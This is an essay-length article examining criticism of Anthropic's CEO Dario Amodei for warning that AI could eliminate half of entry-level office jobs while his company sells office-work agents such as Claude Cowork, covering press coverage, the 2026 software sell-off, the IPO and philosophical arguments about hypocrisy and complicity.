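# Criticism of Anthropic's CEO for warning of job losses while building disruptive AI

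## What Amodei warned of and what his company sells

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models. Since May 2025 he has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within a few years. Over the same period, Anthropic has become one of the leading sellers of AI that does office work. Critics in the press, in politics and in the AI industry have asked whether he can honestly give this warning while his company sells that technology.

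Amodei trained as a physicist. He took his first degree at Stanford, then turned to biology for his doctorate at Princeton. His adviser there, Michael Berry, remembers an idealistic student who wanted skills that might let him cure diseases. Olivier Marre, who worked with him at Princeton on a device for analysing the retina, remembers him as ambitious but without a strong moral quest, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a profile by the news agency AFP. Amodei moved into AI in 2014 at the Chinese search company Baidu, then worked at Google before joining OpenAI in 2016. He rose to vice-president of research at OpenAI and worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, forerunners of the company's ChatGPT.

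In 2021 Amodei founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI staff. The founders worried that OpenAI, under Sam Altman, was not on course to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic has presented itself as the careful company ever since, which is probably one reason critics compare its products so closely with what Amodei says.

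### The warning of May 2025

In an interview with the American news site Axios, Amodei warned that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear because of AI within one to five years, and that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. The interview listed technology, finance, law, consulting and other white-collar professions as at risk. Amodei also complained that AI companies and the government were "sugar-coating" what was coming. Most of the later argument is about this forecast.

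Critics and defenders often argue about slightly different versions of what Amodei predicted. His forecast was that AI *could* do this, and he attached no probability to it. The sentence with the two numbers is the Axios reporters' paraphrase, not a quotation, and the phrase "white-collar bloodbath", which has been linked to Amodei ever since, comes from their headline. His closest quoted statement describes a scenario in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10 percent a year, and "20% of people don't have jobs". Axios described that as one very possible outcome among those he had in mind.

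Amodei's forecast of one to five years, made in May 2025, covers May 2026 to May 2030. The earliest date has passed, but as of December 2026 more than three years remain, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast has failed on its own terms or come true. The interview also contains no calculation linking the loss of half of junior office jobs to the predicted rise in unemployment. That rise would depend on how many such jobs there are and how quickly the people who lose them find other work, and Axios reported no estimate of either.

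The forecast lost some of this caution as it was repeated. Fortune's same-day report, *Anthropic CEO warns AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs* (Morris, 2025), kept the "could". By September, Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Warns That AI Will 'Likely' Replace Jobs* gave the prediction as AI *would* wipe out half of those jobs and unemployment would reach 20 percent, the top of the original range. This was partly Amodei's own doing, since he said at a public event that month that large-scale job loss was "likely enough to happen" that Anthropic felt a need to warn people.

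In the interview, Amodei described how the losses would come about. AI companies would keep improving their models until they matched or beat people at more and more tasks. The government would say little, for fear of losing ground to China or alarming workers, and most of the public would take no notice. Then, almost overnight, employers would see how much money they could save. They would stop creating new jobs, then stop filling the jobs people leave, and finally replace their existing staff. If that order is right, hiring would fall before layoffs rose, and graduates looking for a first job would be affected first.

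Amodei also proposed that companies and government tell workers plainly which jobs were vulnerable. He suggested a "token tax", under which the government would collect and redistribute perhaps 3 percent of the revenue an AI company earns each time someone uses a model, and noted that such a tax was against his own economic interest. He did not propose stopping the technology, which he compared to a train that nobody can halt by stepping in front of it but that people might still steer a few degrees off its course.

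The original Axios article already raised this criticism. It pointed out the irony that Amodei had described these fears after a day on stage promoting his own technology's capabilities, the week after Anthropic released a new model, Claude 4. According to Axios, he acknowledged the contradiction but said workers would be a little better off if the company at least managed to warn them. He also expected sceptics to reply that AI companies were "just hyping it up", and asked them to consider what would happen if the companies were right.

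### The products

Claude is a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Anthropic released it in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic and OpenAI have competed closely to make the most capable models, called frontier models. Most people first encountered such models as chatbots. The user types a question, the model answers, and the user decides what to do with the answer.

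Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes a goal, works out the steps, and carries them out itself with the tools it can access, such as files, a web browser or other programs. The difference matters a good deal for office jobs. A chatbot can tell an analyst how to build an expense spreadsheet, but an agent can build it from a folder of receipts.

Anthropic sells two well-known agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Claude Code writes, tests and corrects programs. The software developer Simon Willison had argued for some time that it was really a "general agent" disguised as a programmer's tool, since a program that can run commands on a computer can do almost anything a computer can do, if the user knows how to ask. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, which removed most of the need to know how to ask. Willison (2026) made his argument again that day, about Cowork, in *First impressions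 of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*.

That product was Claude Cowork. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) explains that the company had noticed people using Claude Code for tasks other than programming, and built Cowork on the same foundations for people who do not write code. The user gives Claude access to a folder and sets it a task. Claude makes a plan and works through it, reading, editing and creating files and keeping the user informed. The launch examples were modest: renaming and sorting downloads, turning screenshots into a list of expenses, and drafting a report from scattered notes.

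By December 2026, the examples had come closer to the work of junior staff in the fields Amodei named. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Cowork*, offers customers a first review of a batch of contracts, with a memo on each one that ties every departure from the customer's standard terms to a clause. Cowork can also reconcile regional accounts against budgets or build a marketing report automatically every Monday. Another Anthropic page, also titled *Claude Cowork*, recommends it to researchers, analysts, operations teams, legal professionals and finance teams.

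In the interview, Axios quoted Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive who had warned that AI was breaking the bottom rungs of the career ladder. One of his examples was first-year lawyers, who learn their trade by reviewing documents. Anthropic now sells a tool for very similar work, on plans that start at about $20 a month.

A tool that does a task does not necessarily eliminate a job. Researchers distinguish automation, in which AI does a task in place of a person, from augmentation, in which AI helps a person do it. The same product can be used for both. Anthropic stresses that users make the consequential decisions and that Cowork returns its work for review, which sounds like augmentation. But a lawyer who checks twenty finished memos is doing a different job from one who writes them, and a firm may need fewer people to do it, or just as many. Anthropic also reports that Cowork users now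 get through tedious work they would otherwise have skipped. Automating that work doesn't put anyone out of a job, because nobody was doing it before.

Anthropic's data on how customers use Claude point towards automation, at least among businesses. In May 2025 Axios, drawing on the company's research, reported that people were using AI models mainly for augmentation, though Amodei expected automation to take over within a couple of years. In September, according to Entrepreneur, Anthropic reported that most businesses using Claude were automating tasks. Because the September finding covers only business customers, it does not prove that usage changed over the summer, but it suggests that customers who employ people tend to use Claude for the automation that Amodei warns could eliminate jobs.

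### The sell-off of February 2026

Investors reacted to Cowork sharply, though not to its first release. On Friday 30 January 2026 Anthropic published 11 plug-ins, add-ons that adapt Cowork to particular kinds of business work. The legal one covered contract review, compliance tracking and the sorting of confidentiality agreements, as reported by Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. The following Tuesday shares in companies that sell software and data to offices fell steeply. CNN (2026) reported these one-day losses:

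| Company or fund | Fall on 3 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| LegalZoom (online legal services) | 19.68% |
| Thomson Reuters (legal and business information) | 15.83% |
| RELX (owner of the legal database LexisNexis) | 14% |
| FactSet (financial data) | 10.51% |
| A fund that tracks the software industry | 5.69% |

Thomson Reuters stock had its largest one-day drop on record. The software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lost about $830 billion in value over six trading days, according to a Reuters figure cited in ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*. Anthropic had described the plug-ins as a fairly minor update.

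CNN's reporters expected the fall to amplify worries about jobs and brought up Amodei's warning in the same article. But the fall is only loosely connected to job losses. Investors feared that companies with access to Claude would cancel their subscriptions to other firms' software, which would hurt Thomson Reuters shareholders but might have little effect on a junior accountant. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which are sometimes wrong. CNN recalled that the chipmaker Nvidia had lost nearly $600 billion in value a year earlier, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap models, and had gone on to become the world's first $5 trillion company.

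Several analysts thought the market had overreacted this time too. *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) reports that analysts at the research firm Gartner called predictions of the death of business software premature. They did not think Cowork could replace the systems on which companies run critical operations. But they did see it as a potential disruptor of "task-level knowledge work", and thought it exposed how much of that work people still do by hand. This possible effect on office tasks is more relevant to Amodei's forecast about jobs than the selloff or the danger to software companies.

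### The size of the business

When Amodei spoke to Axios, Anthropic was a large start-up. In September 2025 investors valued it at $183 billion. By February 2026, according to Nolan, it had more than 300,000 business customers, many of which had started with its programming tools and then bought more. WGCU reported that revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up 1,300 percent on the year before. Most of this money comes from Claude and the products built on it. The prospectus (the document a company publishes for investors before it sells shares) contains indirect evidence that businesses account for more of the revenue than individual subscribers do.

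Anthropic first sold shares to the public, in an initial public offering (IPO), at $83 each. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17. Combined with a private sale of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, the offering raised more than $107 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. WGCU reported that it was the largest IPO in history. Amodei and his six co-founders together own about 10 percent of the company. At the offer price, their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

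Anthropic's IPO prospectus contains the same tension. The company told investors that AI would transform every sector of the world economy more than industrialisation or electricity had, but also that AI's economic value "may come with economic disruption", like that of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude" (quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, 2026). Companies have legal reasons to list their risks before selling shares, so this warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's executives believe than an unprompted one would be. Still, the value of the shares depends on the continued spread of a technology that its makers admit could do worldwide harm, a difficulty raised in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

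### The charges

Critics have drawn several different conclusions from all this, and a person can accept one of them and reject the rest.

- Inconsistency: someone who believes that AI may do such harm should not be racing to build it, an objection that WGCU attributed to sceptics when the shares were listed.
- Self-interest: the warnings serve Anthropic, whether by making its products seem more powerful than they are (the hype charge) or, as some people told AFP, by exploiting public fear.
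- A changing message: Amodei began to tell a different story about jobs once it suited him, a suspicion that gained ground after Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, described him as changing the narrative.
- A forecast that the data do not bear out: Fortune (2026) set the warning against an essay by Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, who found no material rise in US unemployment from AI.

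## How the press portrayed a builder who warns

During 2026, newspapers in many countries ran profiles of Amodei as the man who warns about AI and also builds it. Many of these profiles did not accuse him of anything. A reporter who puts the warnings next to the business because the combination is striking is reporting an irony. An editor who words the same comparison so that readers conclude Amodei did something wrong, without saying why it would be wrong, is implying a fault. A columnist who gives the reason is arguing a fault, which gives readers a claim they can check.

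### The Money Today profile

A profile in the South Korean business daily Money Today both implied a fault and reported an irony. The article, *오픈AI 직원서 독립, 앤트로픽 세운 다리오 아모데이*, appeared on 25 May 2026. Its title line neutrally describes Dario Amodei as having left OpenAI's staff and founded Anthropic. The main headline is much sharper and translates roughly as "The man who warned of 'human extinction', then developed the most destructive model". The Korean verb ending that joins its two halves, *-deoni*, links something a person did to what came afterwards, often with a note of surprise or reproach, so the wording hints that building the model is inconsistent with the warning.

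The Korean word for "destructive", *pagoejeok* (파괴적), can also mean "disruptive" in the business sense of upsetting an established industry with a new product, and Money Today's editors may have had this sense in mind. Choi (2026) used the word that way in March in *‘AI가 SW 대체한다’는 공포 현실로… ‘안전’ 내세우고 판도 흔든다*, a column in the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, writing that Anthropic's disruptive innovation had made companies that sell software by subscription fear it. OneKey's *TIME誌が語るAnthropic* (2026), a company blog post, used the matching Japanese word to translate the title of a TIME feature of 11 March that called Anthropic the world's most disruptive company. The label was common in English too. Quartz wrote that Anthropic had spent years as "the responsible AI company" and in 2026 "became the most disruptive one".

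If the word means "destructive", the headline's accusation is that Amodei warned about a catastrophe and then built the thing most likely to cause it. If it means "disruptive", he built a product that upset the software business. That doesn't conflict with his warning, because a fall in Thomson Reuters' share price doesn't make extinction more likely. Much of the headline's force comes from blurring the two meanings. His warning about job losses would have been a fairer contrast with a disruptive product, because a tool that disrupts office software may well disrupt office work too.

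The article itself begins with the job warning, then gives two more of Amodei's statements, that software will cost almost nothing to produce and that AI companies should pay a tax. The reporter then writes that, "surprisingly", the person who talks this way runs an AI company. After a paragraph on his more recent warnings, the article turns to his life.

The article tells Amodei's life story admiringly. He is the son of a leather craftsman and a library project manager, made the US physics olympiad team as a teenager, and moved into AI after noticing similarities between language models and the brain. The reporter presents his break with OpenAI as a principled choice of safeguards over commercial competition. The article calls "constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles, the company's most distinctive weapon and the essence of Amodei's safety philosophy.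 It also credits Anthropic with resisting Pentagon pressure to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. It ends with Anthropic's $900 billion valuation, a 130 percent rise in quarterly revenue, and growth faster than Zoom's during the pandemic.

The reporter never argues that Amodei is inconsistent. The article gives no reason why someone with his views should not run such a company, and its account of the OpenAI split suggests that he founded Anthropic because of those views. The article never repeats the headline's phrase for human extinction or the word *pagoejeok*. It comes closest to describing disruption in a sentence about fears that Claude would reduce or replace other companies' business. Nothing in the article supports the headline's "most". The reporter compares Anthropic's growth with that of Google and Facebook before they went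 public, but never compares the harm Claude could do with the harm a rival's model could do.

Money Today's profile doesn't mention Mythos, an Anthropic model that would have better supported the phrase "most destructive". Mythos could find security flaws in software as well as an expert could, and Anthropic had held it back. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that some early corporate users had called it a super-weapon and asked Anthropic not to release it, the Korean broadcaster SBS reported. This evidence concerns hacking, though, which is a different risk from human extinction or the loss of office jobs.

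In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), the extended version of his Bloomberg interview, Amodei complained that people cut his remarks on jobs to three seconds of "doom is coming" and drop both his uncertainty and his proposed remedies. Money Today's headline fits this complaint well, but the article fits it less well because the reporter kept the "could" in the forecast and put the tax proposal in the third line.

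### Portraits that report an irony

Several news reports on Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, mentioned only briefly that he was building the technology he warned about. The essay discussed the dangers of AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can use a computer as a remote worker does. Axios, which had the text in advance, introduced him as "the architect of the most powerful and popular AI system for global business" immediately before reporting his warning of civilisation-level damage. The technology site Futurism wrote of technology "he's creating". SBS's *인류 깨어나야"…AI 스타 CEO의 2만 단어 경고 글* (2026) listed the dangers in the essay, including unemployment and inequality, and ended by reporting, without drawing a conclusion, that Anthropic was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $350 billion.

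Exame's *Anthropic, do Claude, cresceu tão rápido que virou um problema* (2026), a Brazilian profile from June, was just as neutral. Its reporter wrote that Anthropic had succeeded commercially while Amodei spoke publicly about the risks of the technology he builds. Emily Chang, who interviewed him for Bloomberg that month, was a little more pointed. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), she introduces him as a man known for warning the world about AI whose company is now a frontrunner worth nearly a trillion dollars. She then asks, without answering, whether anyone can build responsible AI for humanity's benefit while building "the most powerful technology in the world".

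Fortune wrote that building AI while warning about it might be convenient for Anthropic, because the January essay repeatedly credits Claude's "constitution" with reducing various dangers, and the constitution also helps set Claude apart from its competitors. Fortune added that this did not make Amodei insincere, a qualification left out by columnists who call the warnings a sales pitch.

Amodei's role in building AI can also make his warnings more believable. According to La Nación's *La impactante tapa de la revista Time* (2026), he publicly called on 12 September for companies to slow the development of the most powerful models so that safety measures could catch up. The next day, the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo ran a column about his appeal, *앤트로픽 CEO의 ‘경고’* ("The Anthropic CEO's 'warning'"). The columnist opened with predictions that Anthropic's Claude Cowork would take over work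 in the software industry and with fears about Mythos, but did not accuse Amodei of inconsistency. They took the appeal seriously because it was an unusual warning from the serving head of an AI company, noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had expressed agreement, and ended by asking who can slow AI down. The warning was about the pace of AI, however, and the column did not mention Amodei's forecast on jobs.

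### Portraits that imply or argue a fault

Wong (2026) went further in the title and summary line of *Anthropic Is at War With Itself*, a piece for The Atlantic. The summary line describes Anthropic as the company "shouting about AI's dangers" that "can't quite bring itself to slow down". This suggests that Anthropic knows what it ought to do but lacks the will to do it. The description holds only if slowing down alone is the right response to the dangers, which the line takes for granted.

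Comedians can make the same suggestion without stating a premise. In September, Ma (2026) reported in Korean, in *AI는 무기 아냐, 무기 만드는 도구"…SNL서 풍자 소재된 앤트로픽 CEO의 'AI 안전론'*, that the American television show Saturday Night Live had satirised Amodei's contradictory course. The headline includes the line "AI isn't a weapon, it's a tool for making weapons". Ma's summary includes an explanation, that competition over share prices drives Silicon Valley onward even though it knows the danger better than anyone. This fits Anthropic poorly, because its shares were not publicly traded until November.

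The Information, an American technology news site, published a long portrait of Amodei in August, and the portal ifeng published a Chinese translation, *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026). The translation's introduction calls him highly contradictory because he believes AI may threaten human existence yet founded one of the most aggressive frontier-model companies. An Anthropic investor described him as more like a religious leader than a chief executive.

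The portrait also reports that one of Anthropic's directors suggested a publicity campaign about the good AI could do, such as discovering drugs. Amodei refused, saying that this time the matter was more existential for humanity. Then, during the football World Cup, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that opened with gloomy pictures, including a row of tombstones, while a narrator said that people must ask hard questions about AI. Anthropic was presenting itself to a mass audience as the builder that warns, which makes it harder to blame the press for this image.

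Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) appeared in the same week as Money Today's profile and does argue a fault, though a different one. It complains that the two leading AI companies are "trading in hype and doom", which makes it nearly impossible for employers, governments and the public to know what is coming. This criticism is about how the companies inform people about jobs, and it applies equally to OpenAI, whose message was much more cheerful. It isn't very strong as it stands. Two companies can disagree about the future of office work because it is uncertain, and the public would not be better informed if they agreed on a wrong forecast.

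The clearest accusation came after the share sale. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, an essay in the British magazine The New World, d'Ancona (2026) contrasts the company's "pious claims about averting an AI apocalypse" with a trillion-dollar share offering and a pace of development that, in d'Ancona's view, bring one closer. The accusation is specific enough to dispute, and Amodei does dispute it. He told Bloomberg that Anthropic's actions lower the risk of disaster more than they raise it, though nobody has a way to measure which of them is right.

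The Week's *Anthropic* collected four more American verdicts in November:

- Jasmine Sun, in The New York Times, described two convictions that Amodei holds at once: powerful AI might destroy humanity, and survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. Someone who holds both has a motive for building as well as for warning, so Sun's description makes him look less contradictory than most headlines do.
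- Nitasha Tiku, in The Washington Post, reported a former employee's view that many staff think it "responsible" for the company to gain more power, because they believe they are building AI for everyone's benefit.
- Parmy Olson, at Bloomberg, recalled that after Facebook's share offering in 2012 Mark Zuckerberg kept talking about "connecting people" while adding harmful features to keep them scrolling. She wondered whether Amodei would sacrifice safety for sales in the same way. That is a fear about what he may do as head of a listed company, supported by an analogy.
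- Charlie Warzel, in The Atlantic, argued that AI's leading figures in general have adopted a warped logic, in which progress is unstoppable and any slowdown would wreck the economy.

Nearly all these critics are writing about catastrophe, and their arguments do not automatically apply to job losses. A reader could accept all of d'Ancona's summary and still not know whether it is wrong to forecast unemployment while selling Claude Cowork. Unlike an apocalypse, which would leave no one better off, a technology that displaces workers may also cure diseases and make many people richer, so someone could reasonably build it and still want the public to prepare.

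### The Oppenheimer question

In the June interview, Chang asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons. SBS explained the comparison by noting that Amodei has kept warning of AI's dangers while developing it.

He did not reject the comparison to Oppenheimer. According to SBS, he answered that Oppenheimer was a failure, an example of what must not happen, and that a good ending requires checks and balances everywhere. This fits his call, on the day the interview came out, for compulsory independent testing of the most capable models and a binding federal AI regulator modelled on the agency that oversees aircraft safety. On this view, Oppenheimer's story is about what happens when nothing restrains the people who control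 a dangerous technology. That does little to answer those who think Oppenheimer's mistake was to build the bomb.

In the extended interview, less than a minute after the question, Amodei reaffirms his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance that civilisation collapses. Those odds explain why interviewers bring up Oppenheimer. They also make his claim that Anthropic improves the odds crucial, because without it he would be helping to run a risk that he himself considers enormous.

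Oppenheimer is a poor comparison for job losses. He worked for a government at war and had no company selling bombs. The bomb did its damage in an instant, on the orders of a few people. If AI displaces office workers, it will be because many thousands of employers separately decide to use it in their place, and governments will have time to respond as it happens.

### The video-game report

On the weekend after Anthropic's shares began trading, The Wall Street Journal published a profile of Dario and Daniela Amodei. According to Infobae's summary in Spanish, *Los hermanos Amodei y la cultura singular* (2026), the profile covers their childhood in San Francisco, the shared house where many of Anthropic's founders lived at some point, and the company's warnings of extreme risks while it competes to make the most advanced models. One sentence late in the article got far more attention than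 the rest.

The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that useless people could be pacified* quotes the Journal's report that Amodei, while working at OpenAI, debated with colleagues and suggested that immersive video games "might be a solution for the political strife caused by AI-induced joblessness". The Journal attributed this to widely circulated messages on Slack, a workplace chat service.

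A major newspaper has reported, citing written messages, that Amodei raised the idea with colleagues between 2016 and 2020. The sentence gives no more exact date, and it does not quote the messages, so readers cannot tell whether he was proposing something, thinking aloud or half joking. It also does not indicate that he still holds the idea or ever put it forward as a policy.

Other outlets filled in some of these gaps. *Șeful Anthropic crede că jocurile video ar putea fi soluția*, a Romanian report, says in the present tense that Amodei believes video games could be the solution. It dates the messages to around 2016, probably because he joined OpenAI that year. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) called the suggestion "A Plan To Pacify The Masses" in its headline, although the article says only that he "floated" the idea. The betting site Polymarket also used "pacify" in a social media post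 that drew about 1.5 million views, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Suggested 'Immersive Videogames' Could Ease Unrest*. "Pacify" is a harsh word for easing political strife but fairly close to the Journal's meaning, whereas "plan" is inaccurate for a suggestion made in a chat.

The Post Millennial's headline attaches the phrase "useless people" to Amodei, but nothing in the Journal's sentence supports it. The phrase comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom the same article quotes further down. In 2015, Harari wondered what to do with "all these useless people" and guessed that the answer would be a combination of drugs and computer games. The Week made a smaller change when it mentioned in passing, without a date, that Amodei "has suggested immersive video games as a solution" to the question of what people will do if AI takes all the jobs. The Journal's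 sentence was about the narrower problem of political unrest.

More careful accounts were available within days. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO suggested video games could ease AI job-loss unrest, report says* reported that the remark was made at OpenAI and cited the Journal as its source. The Free Press Journal described it as an internal discussion point rather than a policy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Reportedly Floated Immersive Video Games* found no sign that Amodei meant it as a serious plan, and noted the irony that the story came out just as investors were pouring money into Anthropic. Its reporter did criticize the idea itself, arguing that games cannot replace an income, a home or the social value of a job.

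That objection is sound, and Amodei's recent public proposals are closer to it than to the old messages. In June, according to SBS, he called lasting displacement very dangerous and suggested incentives for companies to employ people, or direct support such as a basic income. The messages may even help him on one point because, if the Journal's account is right, he was telling colleagues he worried about mass unemployment from AI before Anthropic existed and he had Claude to sell.

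## Whether warning of job losses while building AI is inconsistent

In July 2025, six weeks after Axios published the job warning, Romero (2025) responded to it in the essay *The AI Job Apocalypse Is Always Nigh*. He wrote "Then stop" in answer to people who build and sell AI and who told him, seemingly expecting thanks, that it would take his job.

Many people have had the same reaction, but it can stand for at least four charges:

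- Contradiction: two things Amodei says cannot both be true.
- Hypocrisy: he breaks a standard that he sets for other people.
- Complicity: he helps to cause a harm that he says he deplores.
- Disbelief: if he meant the warning he would stop building AI, so he does not mean it.

A critic cannot simply add the charge that Amodei is complicit in job losses to the charge that he doesn't believe his own warning. Someone who helps cause a harm deserves more blame if he sees it coming, so the complicity charge is weaker if Amodei doesn't believe the warning.

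### Contradiction

Anthropic's CEO can warn that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and still sell AI without contradicting himself, because only statements can contradict each other and selling a product is not a statement. A tobacconist who says that cigarettes cause cancer is telling the truth, even if it is wrong to sell them. The job losses could likewise happen while Anthropic goes on selling AI, and its sales would be part of the cause.

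Anthropic has come close to contradicting itself in writing, though. In the economic policy framework it published in June, Anthropic (2026) wrote of AI's problems for workers that it takes "no satisfaction in contributing to them" and is "not working to make them more likely". But if Claude contributes to job losses, a better Claude will presumably contribute more, and much of Anthropic's work is making Claude better. The two statements are consistent only if "working to" means "aiming to", so that the second describes the company's purpose rather than its effect.

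In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from the same month, Amodei wrote that enduring displacement is "undesirable and dangerous" and that "we should do everything we can to minimize or prevent it". Taken literally, "everything" includes closing Anthropic. He obviously meant something weaker, perhaps everything compatible with continuing to build AI, but he did not say so. The phrase was careless for someone in his position because it gives critics a standard he does not meet.

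### Hypocrisy

Some philosophers treat hypocrisy as pretence, in which a person advocates principles they do not hold in order to mislead others. Others treat it as making an exception for oneself. *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (Isserow and Klein, 2017) proposes a definition meant to cover both views, on which a hypocrite is someone who has undermined their own claim to moral authority through a mismatch between their judgements and their actions. Moral authority here is, roughly, the standing to guide and criticise others.

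One of their examples is an animal-rights campaigner whose community trusts her on the subject. She condemns other people for eating meat but occasionally sneaks a piece of bacon. A mismatch between words and actions is not enough by itself, they argue, because people also change their minds or give in to temptation.

In the Axios interview, Amodei condemned "sugar-coating" AI's effects on work, and he has himself avoided it fairly well. He did not condemn anyone for building AI when he warned of job losses, so he is not much like the campaigner.

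He and his company have since set other standards that give critics more grounds for the charge. In its June framework, Anthropic wrote that firms, itself included, should where possible use AI in ways that give workers room to adapt. It said they should decide in advance how to use the time AI frees up, and not cut staff by default. But in his January essay, as Fortune reported, Amodei distinguished between customers who want "cost savings" and those who want "innovation", and wrote that any competitive AI company must serve some of both. In June he acknowledged that cost savings often mean a smaller workforce. So Anthropic helps some firms do what it discourages. Because it asks firms to give workers room to adapt only "where possible", this is mild hypocrisy at most.

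Two more of these standards will be easier to check. In his September appeal for a slowdown, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access to its models as its employees have, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. He also proposed that AI companies co-operate voluntarily until regulation arrived. If his rivals slowed down and Anthropic did not, he would be making an exception for himself.

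The other standard concerns jobs directly. Anthropic wrote in June that it would support rules to manage the pace of displacement if disruption went beyond what the economy could absorb, at unemployment of around 10 percent, as long as the rules applied to every firm. If AI pushed unemployment that high and Anthropic then lobbied against such rules, a charge of hypocrisy would be hard to rebut.

Isserow and Klein also point out that speakers can give up their claim to moral authority in advance, for instance by admitting that they are in no position to criticise. Amodei did something similar when he told Axios that it was "a very strange set of dynamics" for a company to warn people about its own technology. Deep Ganguli, who leads the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effect on the labour market, said it felt as if the company might be "speaking out of both sides of our mouths", according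 to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, citing TIME. These admissions are evidence against the idea that Anthropic is pretending, but they don't change Claude's effect on jobs.

Even if Amodei were a hypocrite, his warning about jobs could still be true. Similarly, an animal welfare campaigner who eats bacon can still be right about how slaughterhouses treat pigs. Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't act on it is a fallacy known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Isserow and Klein do allow that hypocrisy can count indirectly against advice, because people who ignore their own advice may not take the matter seriously enough for others to rely on their judgement, or the advice may ask too much.

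Upadhyaya (2023) observes in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming* that accurate blame seems better than silence, even when it is hypocritical. Amodei is forecasting, not blaming anyone, but a similar point applies. If Anthropic is going to sell Claude Cowork anyway, a junior accountant is better off knowing that its chief executive expects job losses.

### Complicity

A person can be complicit in a harm without ever having said a word about it. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, treat complicity as a causal contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. They were concerned with humanitarian work, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord because people will otherwise starve. An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives their measure of blame as a formula:

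blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily, know that they are contributing, and know that what they contribute to is wrong. Badness is how serious the main wrong is. Contribution covers, among other things, how necessary their part was and how close it was to the harm. Shared purpose is the extent to which they want what the wrongdoer wants. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes a good deal to the robbery, but is not responsible for it and so is not to blame.

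Amodei scores high on responsibility because he runs Anthropic voluntarily and his warning about jobs shows that he knows what his product may do. On this account, the warning makes him more blameworthy than a rival who sold the same product but could not have foreseen the consequences. A rival who should have foreseen them would also bear more blame than one who could not. Amodei scores low on shared purpose if one accepts Anthropic's statement that it is "not seeking job displacement", but responsibility can produce blame without shared purpose.

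Critics have difficulty establishing badness. Lepora and Goodin write about contributions to wrongdoing, and an employer who needs fewer clerks and lets some go, with proper notice and severance pay, has not obviously done anything wrong. If badness is zero, the first half of the formula is also zero.

A critic therefore has to say what the wrong is. It might be mass dismissals without any help for the workers, or a government's failure to support those who cannot find other work. In a passage that Hvylya quotes, Amodei writes that displaced workers could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". A society that let this happen while growing much richer would arguably be doing wrong, and a company that supplied the technology and profited from it would have contributed.

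The size of Anthropic's contribution to job losses is also debatable. Employers make the final decision to cut staff, so they are closer to the harm. Anthropic can also argue that rivals such as OpenAI would sell much the same thing (the replaceability argument), but this helps only on some theories of complicity. The philosophy article *Silence as complicity and action as silence* describes one major view based on causal contribution and another based on intentional participation. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that people who knowingly take part in a collective harm are to blame for it even if their own part made no difference, so on this view the replaceability argument does not excuse Amodei.

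Lepora and Goodin think that complicity is sometimes the right choice, when no alternative would do more good. They still count it as a wrong, and would rather people admit this than deny it on the grounds that their intentions were pure. On their view, Amodei could be right to build Claude and still owe something to the people it displaces.

Romero's position is close to this. After writing "Then stop", he says that companies that foresee damage have a duty to avoid it "or at least compensate for" it, which is a softer demand than stopping. Amodei's token tax would be a kind of compensation, but people would receive nothing until a government adopted it.

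### Disbelief

Other critics have inferred Amodei's beliefs and motives from his conduct. In *Is Anthropic's CEO a Psychopath or a Liar?* (June 2025), the blogger Mike McBride compared Amodei's words to a remark about the serial killer John Wayne Gacy, who had supposedly been asking people to stop him before he killed again. McBride offered two explanations: either Amodei believes that AI will ruin people's lives and does not care, or he is making it sound more powerful than it will ever be.

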